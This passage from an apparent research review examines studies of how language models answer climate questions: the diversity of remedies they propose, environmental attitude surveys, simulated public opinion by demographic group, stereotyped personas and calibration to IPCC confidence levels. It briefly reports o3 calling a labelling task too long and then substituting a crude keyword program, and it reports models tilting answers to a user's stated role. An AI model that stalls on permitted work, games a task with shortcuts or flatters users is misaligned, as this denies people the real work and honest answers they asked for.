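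ChatGPT also raised the kind of question that van der Ven had found missing. It suggested that a user who had expressed distrust of scientists and vaccines, but had said nothing about the climate, might want to know who really benefits from the conference's decisions and whether local and Indigenous communities were "included or sidelined". The model was evidently able to discuss power and exclusion, and it did so when the user appeared sceptical of institutions. The researchers put each question to each chatbot only once for each type of user, so another attempt might have produced a different answer.

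*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) supplies part of the baseline that van der Ven's study lacked by comparing chatbots with the same models before post-training. If a model seldom mentions a remedy even before post-training, the training text is the likely reason. If the finished chatbot mentions a remedy less often than the model did before, post-training is the reason.

The researchers tested 29 models. From each of eight families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, they tested a model before post-training, the same model afterwards and a larger post-trained version. The other five were ClimateGPT and four cheaper models from leading developers, including GPT-5-Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model received 64 variants of a request to describe, in one sentence, the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis. Each model answered each variant 50 times, for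 a total of 92,800 answers. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to extract the key terms, then sorted the terms into 48 topics.

They measured diversity by converting each key term into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how far apart the terms are:

*σ* = average of *d*(*wᵢ*, *wⱼ*) over all pairs of terms

Here *d* is the distance in meaning between two terms, and repeated terms count each time. If three replies name solar power, one names a carbon tax, and the distance between the two terms is 0.6, then three of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and three have 0.6, so *σ* is 0.3. If two replies named solar power and two named a carbon tax, four pairs would have a distance of 0.6, and *σ* would be 0.4.

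This score would fall if a chatbot kept repeating itself, but it wouldn't show which remedies had disappeared. For that, the researchers estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer mentioned each topic, while allowing for differences between model families and between prompts. In simplified form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β* × (post-trained) + family effect + prompt effect

In this equation, *p* is the probability that an answer mentions the topic, and "post-trained" is 1 for a chatbot and 0 for the model it came from. A negative *β* means post-training made answers less likely to mention the topic. For example, if a model mentioned a remedy in 20% of its answers before post-training and *β* were −1, the chatbot would mention it in about 8%.

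Peter and colleagues conclude that specialised models can help preserve a broader range of perspectives on climate solutions. They tested one specialised model, ClimateGPT, a version of which had the largest errors in the test of local July temperatures. The range of ideas in a model's answers is evidently separate from their factual accuracy, so a developer could improve one without the other.

The design provides only limited evidence on the dispute about incremental remedies. Narrower answers are not necessarily more cautious, since a chatbot could repeatedly propose a steep carbon tax as easily as public education. The prompt also asked for the best solution in one sentence, which forces a choice, while van der Ven's prompts allowed a list. The sorting into topics was 89% accurate, so about one term in nine may be in the wrong topic. Such errors hardly matter for renewable energy, but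 they could distort the figures for remedies that chatbots mention in only one answer out of a hundred, which may include radical ones.

The comparison also uses a model before post-training, rather than people, as its baseline. Peter and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of narrowing conservative, because such a model already represents a reduced version of what people have written. They add that the baseline can't be used to judge whether the lost remedies were any good. Post-training that removed a useless remedy would lower the diversity score but improve the answer.

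## What environmental attitudes models express in surveys

A chatbot that proposes only familiar remedies can still describe environmental problems as very serious. When researchers give language models pollsters' questionnaires, most models express more concern about the environment than the public does. The significance of this result depends partly on how a model fills in a questionnaire.

### Giving a questionnaire to a model

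Researchers can give a model the same attitude survey they would give a person, by showing it a statement and recording whether it chooses "agree", "strongly disagree" or another option. Kunkel and colleagues did this in German with 17 statements from the German government's environmental survey. Seven are mainly about feelings, such as worry about the environment that future generations will inherit. The other ten are about judgements, such as whether the industrialised world has already reached natural limits to growth. The researchers instructed the model to evaluate each statement "according to the best information available" and to reply with a single number and no explanation.

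A second method uses the model's probabilities instead of its reply. Before it produces a word, a model gives every candidate a score *z*, including the letters A, B and C that label the options. Researchers can turn the scores for those letters into probabilities:

P(A) = e^*z*(A) / [e^*z*(A) + e^*z*(B) + e^*z*(C)]

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Unlike a single reply, these probabilities show how close the model came to choosing another option.

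Models often don't keep to a survey's answer format. Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, gave five models questionnaires about sustainability and AI, 100 times each. In early trials, the models added explanations, or disclaimers that began "As an AI, I cannot". The final prompt banned apologies, disclaimers and words such as "cannot" and "however". A model that followed this prompt could not answer that something depends on the circumstances.

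Forcing models to choose an answer can change survey results. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested ten models on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but did not require a choice, three of the four GPT versions never picked one, and the fourth picked one only once. The researchers read 100 replies, from all ten models, that made no valid choice. In 95% the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63% it argued both sides.

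They then asked GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model shifted from disagreement to agreement on any statement. Both models date from 2023, and later research has not settled how forced choice distorts answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, cites one study in which models' choices were close to random after correction for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural leanings were stronger without fixed options, and a third found the two formats fairly consistent.

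A forced choice can still show which of the offered answers a model leans towards, and whether one model leans further than another under the same prompt, but not whether the model would raise the subject unprompted or take a side in an ordinary reply.

### Thirty-one models and the German public

Kunkel and colleagues combined the answers into two scores from 0 to 10, one for concern ("affect") and one for judgement ("cognition"). Of the 31 models, 19 scored above the 2024 German average on both, four scored below it on both, and the other eight were mixed. The survey also sorts Germans into five attitude groups, and every model came closer to the committed, individually sustainable or ambivalent groups than to the two that oppose ambitious climate policy.

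The lean is moderate. Twenty-two models lay within one standard deviation of the public's average, so their answers would not be unusual for a German adult. The chart combines two scores, so this range is an ellipse that contains only about 39% of people if the scores follow a bell curve. The researchers give 68%, which is correct for a single score. The 22 models are therefore closer to the average German than the researchers' figure would imply.

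Some of the lean could come from a tendency to agree with statements, like the one Röttger and colleagues found. Agreement is the green answer to 12 of the 17 statements. A model that strongly agreed with all 17, including the claim that people exaggerate the consequences of climate change, would score about 7 on both scales, and most models scored between 6 and 10. The researchers tested models for blind agreement with statements such as "Paris is located in Spain" and dropped those that failed. A model with a milder tendency to agree could still pass, but people who take surveys have that tendency too, so it would not explain the whole gap.

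The comparison is also uneven because survey respondents were asked for their own views, while models were instructed to use the best information available. For example, a model that followed this instruction would agree with the survey statement that climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany, because the science supports it. Part of the gap between models and the public may therefore reflect knowledge rather than values.

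Neither a model's size nor its country of origin seemed to affect its scores. However, the researchers excluded eight small or medium-sized models, five for failing the simple factual questions and three because their choices depended on the order of the options, so size could still matter among weaker models. A few developers' models had similar scores. Both Grok models were among the six lowest, while three Claude models and GPT-4.1 had very high judgement scores but rather low concern. Variants of the German model Sauerkraut differed although they share a Llama base, which suggests that post-training can shift these attitudes.

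### Carbon prices and household emissions

The models' answers were less green when they had to put a price on carbon dioxide emissions. Most valued a tonne at between €50 and €200, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage from a tonne emitted in 2024 at €300. Eleven models gave figures of up to €100, roughly in line with the price of permits in the European Union's emissions trading system, which averaged €73.43 at auction in 2025. Those models may have repeated a market price that appears often in the news.

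But the prices models give are weak evidence of their attitudes. For nitrogen and phosphorus pollution, the models' answers ranged from a few euros to thousands, against agency estimates of about €107,000 and €93,000. Kunkel and colleagues warn that models handle large numbers badly. When the researchers asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions.

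The study's questions about daily life are easier to interpret. The researchers asked the models how many flights the user should take each year, how much meat to eat each week, how far to drive and so on, then converted the answers into emissions. Someone who followed the advice would save from under 1 tonne to about 5 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, depending on the model. The five models with the largest savings, at 4 to 5 tonnes, included Gemini, Qwen and GPT models, while both Grok models were in the lowest third. Country of origin again made little difference, since the top eight and the bottom four both included American, German, French and Chinese models.

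These savings are only potential, since an electric car reduces emissions if it replaces a petrol car but not if its owner used to cycle. Models with higher judgement scores generally recommended actions with larger savings, although DeepSeek-Chat combined a high score with small savings. The prices models put on pollution and nature were only weakly related to their other answers.

### How a role changes the answers

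Kunkel and colleagues also tested whether a role changes a model's attitudes. They prompted three models with six professional roles, including chief financial officer (CFO), scientist and campaigner for an environmental group. Each role came in two wordings, one assigning it to the model ("You are the CFO of a large corporation") and one to the user ("I am the CFO of a large corporation").

They treated the two scores as coordinates on a map and measured how far each role moved the model from its usual position:

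distance = √[(change in concern)² + (change in judgement)²]

Suppose a model normally scores 8 for both concern and judgement. As a CFO it scores 6.8 for concern and 7.1 for judgement, so the changes are 1.2 and 0.9 and the straight-line distance is 1.5. As a campaigner it scores 8.6 and 8.8, a distance of 1.0. The average distance for these two roles is 1.25. The actual measure averages the distances for all six roles.

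| Model | Average shift, "You are..." | Average shift, "I am..." | Gap between the average positions for the two wordings | Distance from real attitude groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.03 | 1.63 | 0.55 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 0.26 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 2.29 |

Grok's scores shifted the most on average when the model was given a role, and Claude's shifted the most when the user was given one. GPT-5.2's scores shifted the least in both cases. The averages don't show direction, but the researchers' charts show that the campaigner role raised both scores in all three models, while the role of an economically liberal politician tended to lower them.

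Kunkel and colleagues conclude that the choice between "You are" and "I am" matters least for GPT-5.2, based on the gap between its average positions under the two wordings. That conclusion is doubtful, because movements in opposite directions cancel out in an average. If "You are" moved the CFO down two points and the campaigner up two, and "I am" moved them down one and up one, neither average would change and the gap would be zero. GPT-5.2 moved 1.28 points under one wording and 0.74 under the other, a larger difference than either of the other models showed.

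The last column comes from a separate test, in which the prompt described the outlook of one of the survey's five attitude groups. For the populist opposition, for example, the user said that the ecological crisis was not that dramatic. The models' answers were still about two points away from the real group's.

The researchers interpret the "I am" shifts as sycophancy, but a model told "I am the CFO" may be answering on the user's behalf. Many of the statements are in the first person, such as "It worries me when I think about" the state of the environment. After a user's introduction as a CFO, "me" most naturally refers to the user. The standard prompt encourages this reading because it also includes "I live in a two-person household in a large German city". Estimating how worried a CFO would be is a reasonable way to answer the question, even if the estimate is a stereotype.

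Analysing the answers to each statement separately would help to tell the two explanations apart. Whether climate change threatens the foundations of life in Germany does not depend on the user's job, so a model that changes its answer to that statement for a CFO is adjusting a factual judgement to suit the user. If only the answers about worry and anger change, the model may just be answering on the user's behalf.

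### Models and the publics of 72 countries

A German benchmark can't show whether models resemble another country's public more closely. *AI and Climate Change Discourse* (Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with the Peoples' Climate Vote 2024, a telephone survey of 73,765 people in 77 countries by the United Nations Development Programme and the University of Oxford. Data were available for 72 of those countries. The models included GPT-4o and Grok-2, but five of the eight were small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

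The researchers read off each model's probabilities for the options and compared them with the shares of people who chose each option. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. For one question, it is

distance = √[½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)]

where *p* is the model's probability for an option, *q* is the share of people who chose it, and *m* is the average of the two. The researchers averaged the distance over the survey's questions.

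The models' answers did not clearly match those of any country or group of countries. The median distance between a model and its closest country was 0.34, compared with 0.13 between countries that are geographically or culturally similar. The models were not systematically closer to the rich G7 countries than to the BRICS group or to oil exporters. Answers from Qwen, a Chinese model, differed notably from those of people in China. Locatelli and colleagues take these results as evidence against the common assumption that models favour Western views, at least on climate change.

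However, a model can be far from a country's public on this measure even when it shares the majority opinion. If 80% of people choose one option and the model gives that option a probability of 100%, the distance is 0.33, almost the same as the study's median. Locatelli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models put too much probability on a single answer. The distances may therefore reflect the models' certainty as much as their views, which would make a real lean towards one region hard to detect.

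The study's second analysis, which grouped the questions into three themes, is less affected by this problem because it uses average answers. On future policy and the effects of climate change in daily life, models' answers generally showed more concern than the average person's in most countries, except that Llama's showed less concern than most countries' on daily life. On what governments and businesses are doing now, most models' answers were closer to people's. Across the three themes together, most models were clear outliers, with a combination of views that matched no country's.

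Some of the questions make little sense for a model. One asks how well "your country" is addressing climate change, though the standard prompt named no country. Another asks how much climate change has affected big decisions for the respondent's family. A model must still choose an option, and may rely on superficial cues. All eight models tended to give higher probabilities to options closer in meaning to the question, with correlations between distance and probability of −0.28 to −0.54. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a typical citizen of a country often brought its answers closer to that country's, though not for Pakistan.

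### Choosing policies and budgets

In *EcoEval*, a set of climate tests from a 2025 workshop, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes asked eight models to make policy instead of rating statements. The models included Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt told each model that its job was to design US climate policy and to choose a value within a given range for each of 16 items, including a coal tax, a carbon price and subsidies for electric vehicles. The researchers took the items from the En-ROADS simulator and checked whether each choice would raise or lower emissions compared with the status quo.

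All the models mostly chose values that would lower emissions, except on population growth and taxes on bioenergy and nuclear power. The researchers attribute these exceptions to an inconsistent understanding of trade-offs. But a choice that conflicts with the simulator does not always show a misunderstanding. The test counts a bioenergy subsidy as a step backwards, for example, though many governments subsidise bioenergy as a renewable fuel.

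The ranges also favour green results. Models could set the coal tax anywhere from −$15 to $100 a ton. If the status quo is no tax, a random value would count as an improvement 87% of the time. The figure for the oil tax is 85%, and the carbon price could not go below zero. The prompt's mention of "climate policy" also hints at what the values should achieve. The size of each value is therefore more informative than its direction, since carbon prices of $10 and $240 both count as improvements but imply very different policies.

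In addition to giving questionnaires, Bush and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large to divide a budget of one million between a greener supply chain and the use of AI in advertising. All five gave more to the supply chain, with averages ranging from 541,000 for DeepSeek to 727,500 for Llama.

The study's figures give little support for the researchers' conclusion that the patterns in the questionnaires carry over to practical decisions. Of the five models, DeepSeek rated sustainability highest relative to AI but gave it the smallest budget. Llama was by far the most optimistic that AI and sustainability can support each other, yet it gave the AI project the least money. Chance could explain the mismatch, since there were only five models and most of the importance ratings differed little. But DeepSeek and Mistral were the only pair whose ratings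 differed significantly, and DeepSeek gave sustainability less money than Mistral did despite rating it higher.

### Strong concern, modest remedies

Someone can be very worried about climate change and still think the best response is a carbon tax or another of the incremental remedies that van der Ven criticised. The household advice that Kunkel and colleagues collected is also incremental. Flying less, eating less meat and installing a heat pump could cut a person's emissions by several tonnes, but would not change who owns the power stations or how banks lend.

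Surveys also make it easy for a model to give strong answers, because it only has to agree with a statement. When asked an open question, the model has to come up with remedies itself, and it will tend to suggest familiar ones.

The values a model expresses in questionnaires may not match those in its everyday replies. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the values that eight open models expressed in questionnaires with the values in replies they were likely to give to everyday queries. To estimate the latter, it measured the probability each model assigned to 520 ready-made replies, which had been linked to particular values through ratings by 681 people. Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies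 was only about 0.3.

Song and colleagues attribute part of the gap to statements that make it obvious what they measure, so a model can pick the socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the statements to be less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent. A statement about outrage at plastic in the oceans is as obvious as the original ones. Song and colleagues also found that telling a model to adopt a demographic identity changed its questionnaire answers but not its likely replies, so the shifts that Kunkel and colleagues measured for CFOs and campaigners might be smaller in ordinary advice. However, Song and colleagues' study was not specifically about the environment, and the probability of a ready-made reply only approximates what a model would write.

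A larger study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 everyday dilemmas and compared 25 models' recommendations with their self-ratings. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but in dilemmas that divided people, most models recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. In a dilemma about a flash sale for a trip to Iceland, all ten people consulted advised waiting to check work schedules and savings, while Grok 4 recommended booking.

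The models also gave uniform advice where people were evenly split. On average, a model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its repeated answers, and models from different developers gave matching recommendations at least 83% of the time. If environmental advice follows the same pattern, users could get a narrow set of remedies whichever chatbot they choose, even on matters that divide the public.

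Models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behaviour even when the questionnaire is designed for models rather than people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 100 questions based on traits that appear in models' own behaviour, and still found a gap between self-reports and behaviour for every trait except wordiness. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), however, found that a sufficiently detailed questionnaire predicted what a model did later in the same session about as well as people's intentions predict their actions. When the questionnaire and the task took place in separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but held for two other behaviours.

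Kunkel and colleagues found a link between models' judgement scores and their household advice, but it is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks because both came from forced answers to short questions. Their questionnaire could be used for a better test. One of its ten judgement statements says that only a fundamental reorganisation of the economy and of people's way of life can solve environmental problems. Researchers could look up each model's answer to that statement and then ask the same model, in an open question, what should be done. They would need the individual answer because a model could reject the statement outright, give the greenest answer to the other nine and still score 9 overall.

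## How models portray the climate opinions of different groups

Song and colleagues found that giving a model a demographic identity changed its questionnaire answers. Some researchers use this method to estimate what a group of people thinks. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, they do so because surveys are slow and expensive, and fewer people now agree to take part. A campaign could also try out a message on simulated voters before paying for a real trial. Officials also use models to summarise what thousands of people have written in a public consultation.

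### How a simulated respondent works

The usual method, known as silicon sampling, starts from a real survey. Researchers give the model a short profile of each respondent, such as "You are a 40 year old White, non-Hispanic male", followed by education, income, politics and region. They then ask it a survey question and compare its answer with the respondent's.

Researchers can score a model's predictions person by person or compare only the totals, and the two scores can differ widely. Suppose 70 out of 100 people believe that global warming is happening, and a model also predicts 70 believers. The total is exactly right, but the model could be wrong about as many as 60 people if it classified all 30 doubters as believers and 30 believers as doubters.

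### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* (Lee, Peng and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test on climate opinions. It compared answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which developers have since replaced, with American surveys from 2017 and 2021. The models could reproduce how people had voted for president, but not their opinions on global warming. George Mason University's 2024 summary of the study reports that models given only demographic profiles predicted that nearly everyone believes global warming is happening, while about 73% of American adults do.

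The predictions improved when the profile also included how important the person considered global warming, how often they discussed it and whether they knew about the scientific consensus. With this information, GPT-4 predicted between 53% and 91% of answers correctly, depending on the question. But these details are close to the opinions the model is supposed to predict, and researchers usually have to survey people to get them.

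Accuracy also depends on how much people's real answers vary. According to Splinter's *Why Ask People What They Think About Climate Change*, the best score on whether global warming is happening fell from 85% to 75% when "don't know" was an option. Answering "yes" for everybody would have been right about 73% of the time, so the profiles added very little.

Even GPT-4 given the fuller profiles underestimated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening. A campaign that relied on its estimates might have neglected people who already agreed with the campaign's message.

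### Six models and 978 Americans

A different team from the one that tested US counties ran a more detailed comparison between September and November 2025, reported in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They gave six models the profiles of 978 people from a December 2024 survey and asked 20 questions about each person. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and four small open ones: Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. The profiles did not include people's interest in the climate.

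The researchers put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the person's answer from the model's:

scaled answer = (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

gap = model's scaled answer − person's scaled answer

If someone is "not very worried" (2 out of 4) and the model predicts "somewhat worried" (3 out of 4), the gap is 0.67 − 0.33, or about +0.33. A positive gap means the model overstated the person's concern about the climate or support for acting on it.

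The next table shows how much groups differed in the survey and in the models' predictions, with the other characteristics in the analysis held constant.

| Comparison | Real difference | Difference predicted by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +0.043 | +0.021 |
| Black and White respondents | +0.025 | +0.055 |
| Hispanic and White respondents | +0.044 | +0.033 |
| Very liberal people and moderates | +0.115 | +0.097 |
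| Liberals and moderates | +0.091 | +0.061 |
| Conservatives and moderates | −0.121 | −0.111 |
| Very conservative people and moderates | −0.177 | −0.254 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that models compress American opinion, making concerned groups sound less concerned and unconcerned groups sound more concerned. Most of their results fit that description, but in the largest error the models exaggerated a difference, putting very conservative people 0.254 below moderates when the real gap was 0.177. The models also doubled the difference between Black and White respondents.

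As further evidence of compression, the researchers found that the models' answers varied 28% less than people's, on average. Some loss of variety is unavoidable with this method, because two people with the same profile may disagree, but a model that gives its best guess will usually answer the same for both. Llama 3 lost much more variety than that. For every profile, it answered that global warming is happening, the same mistake the older GPT models had made.

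The gaps may be larger than they look. The paper's figures for variety suggest that the researchers divided by five on every question, even those with three or four options. If they scaled the gaps the same way, a gap of 0.10 on a four-option question is half a step between answers, rather than the three-tenths the published formula gives. The data also contain some impossible answers, such as a 6 on the four-option question about worry, probably because the general instructions allowed any number from 1 to 6.

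### Race and gender together

The study's main finding is that the models misjudged how the gender gap in climate concern varies by race. They predicted that women of every race care more about the climate than men of the same race. This was true of the White and Hispanic respondents, but Black men in the survey were slightly more concerned than Black women. Compared with their errors for men of the same race, the models' predictions were 0.030 too low for White women and 0.043 too high for Black women.

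Errors like these can disappear from an average. The models made very conservative Hispanic men sound more concerned than they were, by about 0.10, and very conservative Hispanic women less concerned, by about 0.14. In a group with equal numbers of each, the average error is

(0.10 − 0.14) / 2 = −0.02

The model's error is 0.02 for very conservative Hispanics as a whole, but typically 0.12 for men and women separately. An auditor who checked only the whole group might therefore call the model accurate.

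Opinion polls show the same pattern on a larger scale. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, describe an earlier test in which simulated answers to common political questions came within four percentage points of the real totals. The error averaged 10 points within subgroups and reached 30 in the smallest. Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Some of the 30-point error could also come from chance in the human survey, since a sample of 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points.

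Small numbers are also a serious problem in Kim and colleagues' study. It included 135 Hispanic and 105 Black respondents, and 9% of all respondents were very conservative. If that share was similar in every group, the figures for very conservative Hispanic men and women come from about six people each, and those for very conservative Black men, whom the models underestimated badly, come from about five. The researchers tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe their results as exploratory.

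A much larger study, Rennard and Xypolopoulos's *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), gives another reason for caution. It compared eight models with 15 rounds of American surveys on many subjects, leaving out any subgroup with fewer than 20 people. It found that the opinions of real subgroups are roughly additive. The opinion of Black women, for example, is close to what one gets by adding the usual effect of being Black to the usual effect of being a woman. A gender difference that reverses among Black Americans would be an exception. It may be real, but it could also be a chance result from one survey with about a hundred Black respondents. Earlier rounds of the same climate survey, which has run since 2008, could show which it is.

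Both studies found that models handle combinations of characteristics badly. In 75% to 82% of the subgroups that Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested, one characteristic explained a simulated person's answers better than two added together, and a third characteristic added almost nothing. The models tended to ignore race and religion, although these had the strongest influence on real people's opinions. Changing the wording of the prompt did not fix this.

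Other details in a profile can even reverse the direction of an error. When Kim and colleagues told the models only that a person was Black, the models underestimated the person's concern relative to their error for White people, as GPT-4 had done in 2024. With the full profile, they overestimated it. For women, the change went in the opposite direction. An audit that varies one characteristic at a time could therefore produce the opposite result from one that uses realistic profiles.

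Post-training may explain why some predictions barely change with the profile. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that training on raters' preferences can entrench certain viewpoints, which the model then expresses whichever person it is simulating. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, measured a similar pull towards the model's default position in simulated conversations, including some about climate change. Most models favour pro-environmental views when the prompt names no group, so this pull would make sceptics sound too concerned. It cannot explain why the six models made very conservative people sound less concerned than they are.

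Newer models are not always better at predicting people's answers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but in Verasight's comparison of OpenAI models, the small GPT-4o mini did better than the later o3 and GPT-5.

### When GPT-4 speaks for a group

A model that writes in a group's voice can also reduce the group's members to one trait. In *Simulating Climate Change Discussion with Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 for a school programme in which students practise talking about climate change with simulated people. In December 2023 they had it play 32 characters, each defined by a single trait such as "low-income" or "conservative", and collected 11,850 replies in which it completed sentences about the environment and climate change.

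To measure caricature, the researchers compared the wording of each reply with words typical of the character and words typical of the issue. A score near 1 means the reply is mostly about the character's identity, and a score near 0 means it is mostly about the issue. White and able-bodied characters both scored 0.03, while conservatives scored 0.48. Scores were generally higher for marginalised groups. GPT-4 usually portrayed characters with a physical disability as wheelchair users, and characters with mental health conditions repeatedly mentioned their anxiety. One multiracial character, asked about the environment, described the jungles of their Filipino side and the deserts of their Algerian roots.

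Characters who were "dismissive" of climate change had the highest score, 0.65. This is weaker evidence of caricature because the prompt defined these characters by their attitude to the subject they were discussing. The prompts also named only one trait per character, which makes a model more likely to emphasize it. The researchers had no replies from real people for comparison, so they could not say how often a real wheelchair user would mention the wheelchair.

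In a related study, *AI for Climate Justice*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-4 several traits at once, along with a county in California. Stereotypes were less common in this study. The researchers labelled 667 passages in 100 messages and marked six as explicit stereotypes and eight as inaccurate. For example, GPT-4 gave an Indigenous person the username "FreeSpiritLove" and assumed that all Middle Eastern communities were Muslim. Omissions were more common. Only 11 passages dealt with the systems behind racial and gender inequality, and one questioned a colonial point of view, while 262 concerned community action and resilience. Van der Ven's team found a similar emphasis on raising awareness when chatbots answered as themselves.

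### Outside the United States

Almost all the research on how models portray the climate opinions of groups within a country comes from the United States. Studies of whole countries suggest that the errors would be larger elsewhere. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang used an international survey of values and found that ChatGPT simulated people best in Western, English-speaking and developed countries, especially the United States.

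Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested four models on predicting how willing people in 125 countries think others are to contribute money to climate action. The models were off by about five percentage points on average, roughly as accurate as ordinary statistical methods. They did worse in poorer countries with less internet access, where a cheap substitute for a survey would be most useful. Accurate national averages also don't show how accurate the models are for groups within a country, and American categories such as "Hispanic" or "conservative" would not fit Nigeria or Indonesia.

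### Consulting the public

Kim and colleagues warn that officials who use AI to summarise public comments could misreport what some groups think, but their experiment doesn't test this. Their models predicted opinions from a profile, whereas a tool that summarises comments works from people's own words. Such a tool could still omit a minority's views, but researchers would have to compare real comments with the summaries to find out.

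The results apply more directly to an agency that replaces a consultation with simulated residents. It could estimate overall opinion about right and still misjudge the groups it most needs to reach. Small groups are the most tempting to simulate because they are hard to survey, but this also means there are few real answers to check the simulation against. Lee and colleagues recommend using models for preliminary work, such as designing a survey or generating hypotheses. Mistakes matter less at that stage if a survey of real people follows.

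The models were told to play a survey respondent and pick a number, so these findings don't show that a chatbot gives a Black woman a worse answer when she asks why summers are getting hotter. She wants an explanation that doesn't depend on her identity. Predicting that somebody holds an opinion is also different from endorsing it. The findings do matter when a journalist asks a chatbot what Hispanic conservatives think about carbon rules, or a campaigner asks for a message that will appeal to Black voters. Either could get a stereotype, with no survey figure to check it against.

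## Whether answers overstate or understate climate risk

To judge whether a chatbot overstates or understates the danger of climate change, researchers usually compare its answers with IPCC reports, which give a level of certainty for most findings. A chatbot can report a finding correctly but misstate how certain the finding is.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far scientists agree. It is rated very low, low, medium, high or very high. Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy*, from the R Street Institute, an American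 think tank, gives examples. Human activity has likely increased rain and snowfall over land since 1950, and it is very unlikely that the land and oceans will switch from absorbing carbon to releasing it by 2100.

The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales are easy to confuse. Scientists can have high confidence that an event is unlikely, and low confidence in a finding means that the evidence is thin or conflicting, not that the finding is probably false. OpenAI's o3 confused the two scales in a test described in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). When asked to label 300 IPCC statements by confidence, it replied that the task was too long. After repeated prompting, it wrote a short program that chose "high" for sentences containing "very likely" and "low" for those containing "unlikely". The program was right 40.7% of the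 time, compared with 36.2% for three educated non-experts.

Neither scale measures harm, and as the R Street Institute points out, an improbable event with severe consequences can pose a greater risk than a probable one with mild consequences. In its latest full assessment, the IPCC projects a likely sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 under the highest-emissions scenario. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough. A chatbot that says the sea "will rise two metres" therefore overstates the risk, but giving only the likely range understates it.

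### GPT models and the 2023 Synthesis Report

In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang summarises a 2025 study conducted with Zheng. The researchers took statements about the effects of climate change from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report and asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate their confidence in each, first directly and then in the role of a climate scientist. The models generally gave higher confidence ratings than the IPCC had, and the gap grew when they answered as scientists.

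For example, the IPCC has high confidence that extreme weather increasingly drives people from their homes in Africa, Asia and North America, but only medium confidence that it does so in Central and South America. If low counts as 0, medium as 1, high as 2 and very high as 3, the IPCC's score for Central and South America is 1. A model that answered "high" when asked directly would overestimate by one step, and if it answered "very high" when asked to answer as a scientist, it would overestimate by two.

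Tamang's doctoral thesis, *Climate in the Machine* (2025), reports the same comparison, which used non-parametric methods. These typically use the order of the ratings, not the exact distances between them, which suits a scale on which the step from low to medium may not equal the step from medium to high. With such methods, however, even a small gap can be statistically significant if it is nearly always in the same direction. Neither the thesis abstract nor Tamang's summary gives the size of the overestimate, the number of statements or the names of the models, so it is unclear whether a user would notice the difference. The thesis also mentions a baseline model that did not overestimate.

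Both accounts describe the result as an exaggeration of the impacts of climate change, but the ratings measure confidence in a finding, not the size of the impact. Overstating confidence that storms displace people in Peru makes the harm sound more certain without raising the number of people expected to move. Overstating confidence in a reassuring finding would play down the risk. This would happen, for example, if the IPCC had medium confidence that a crop would benefit from warming in Canada and a model answered "very high".

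### The size of the gap in other models

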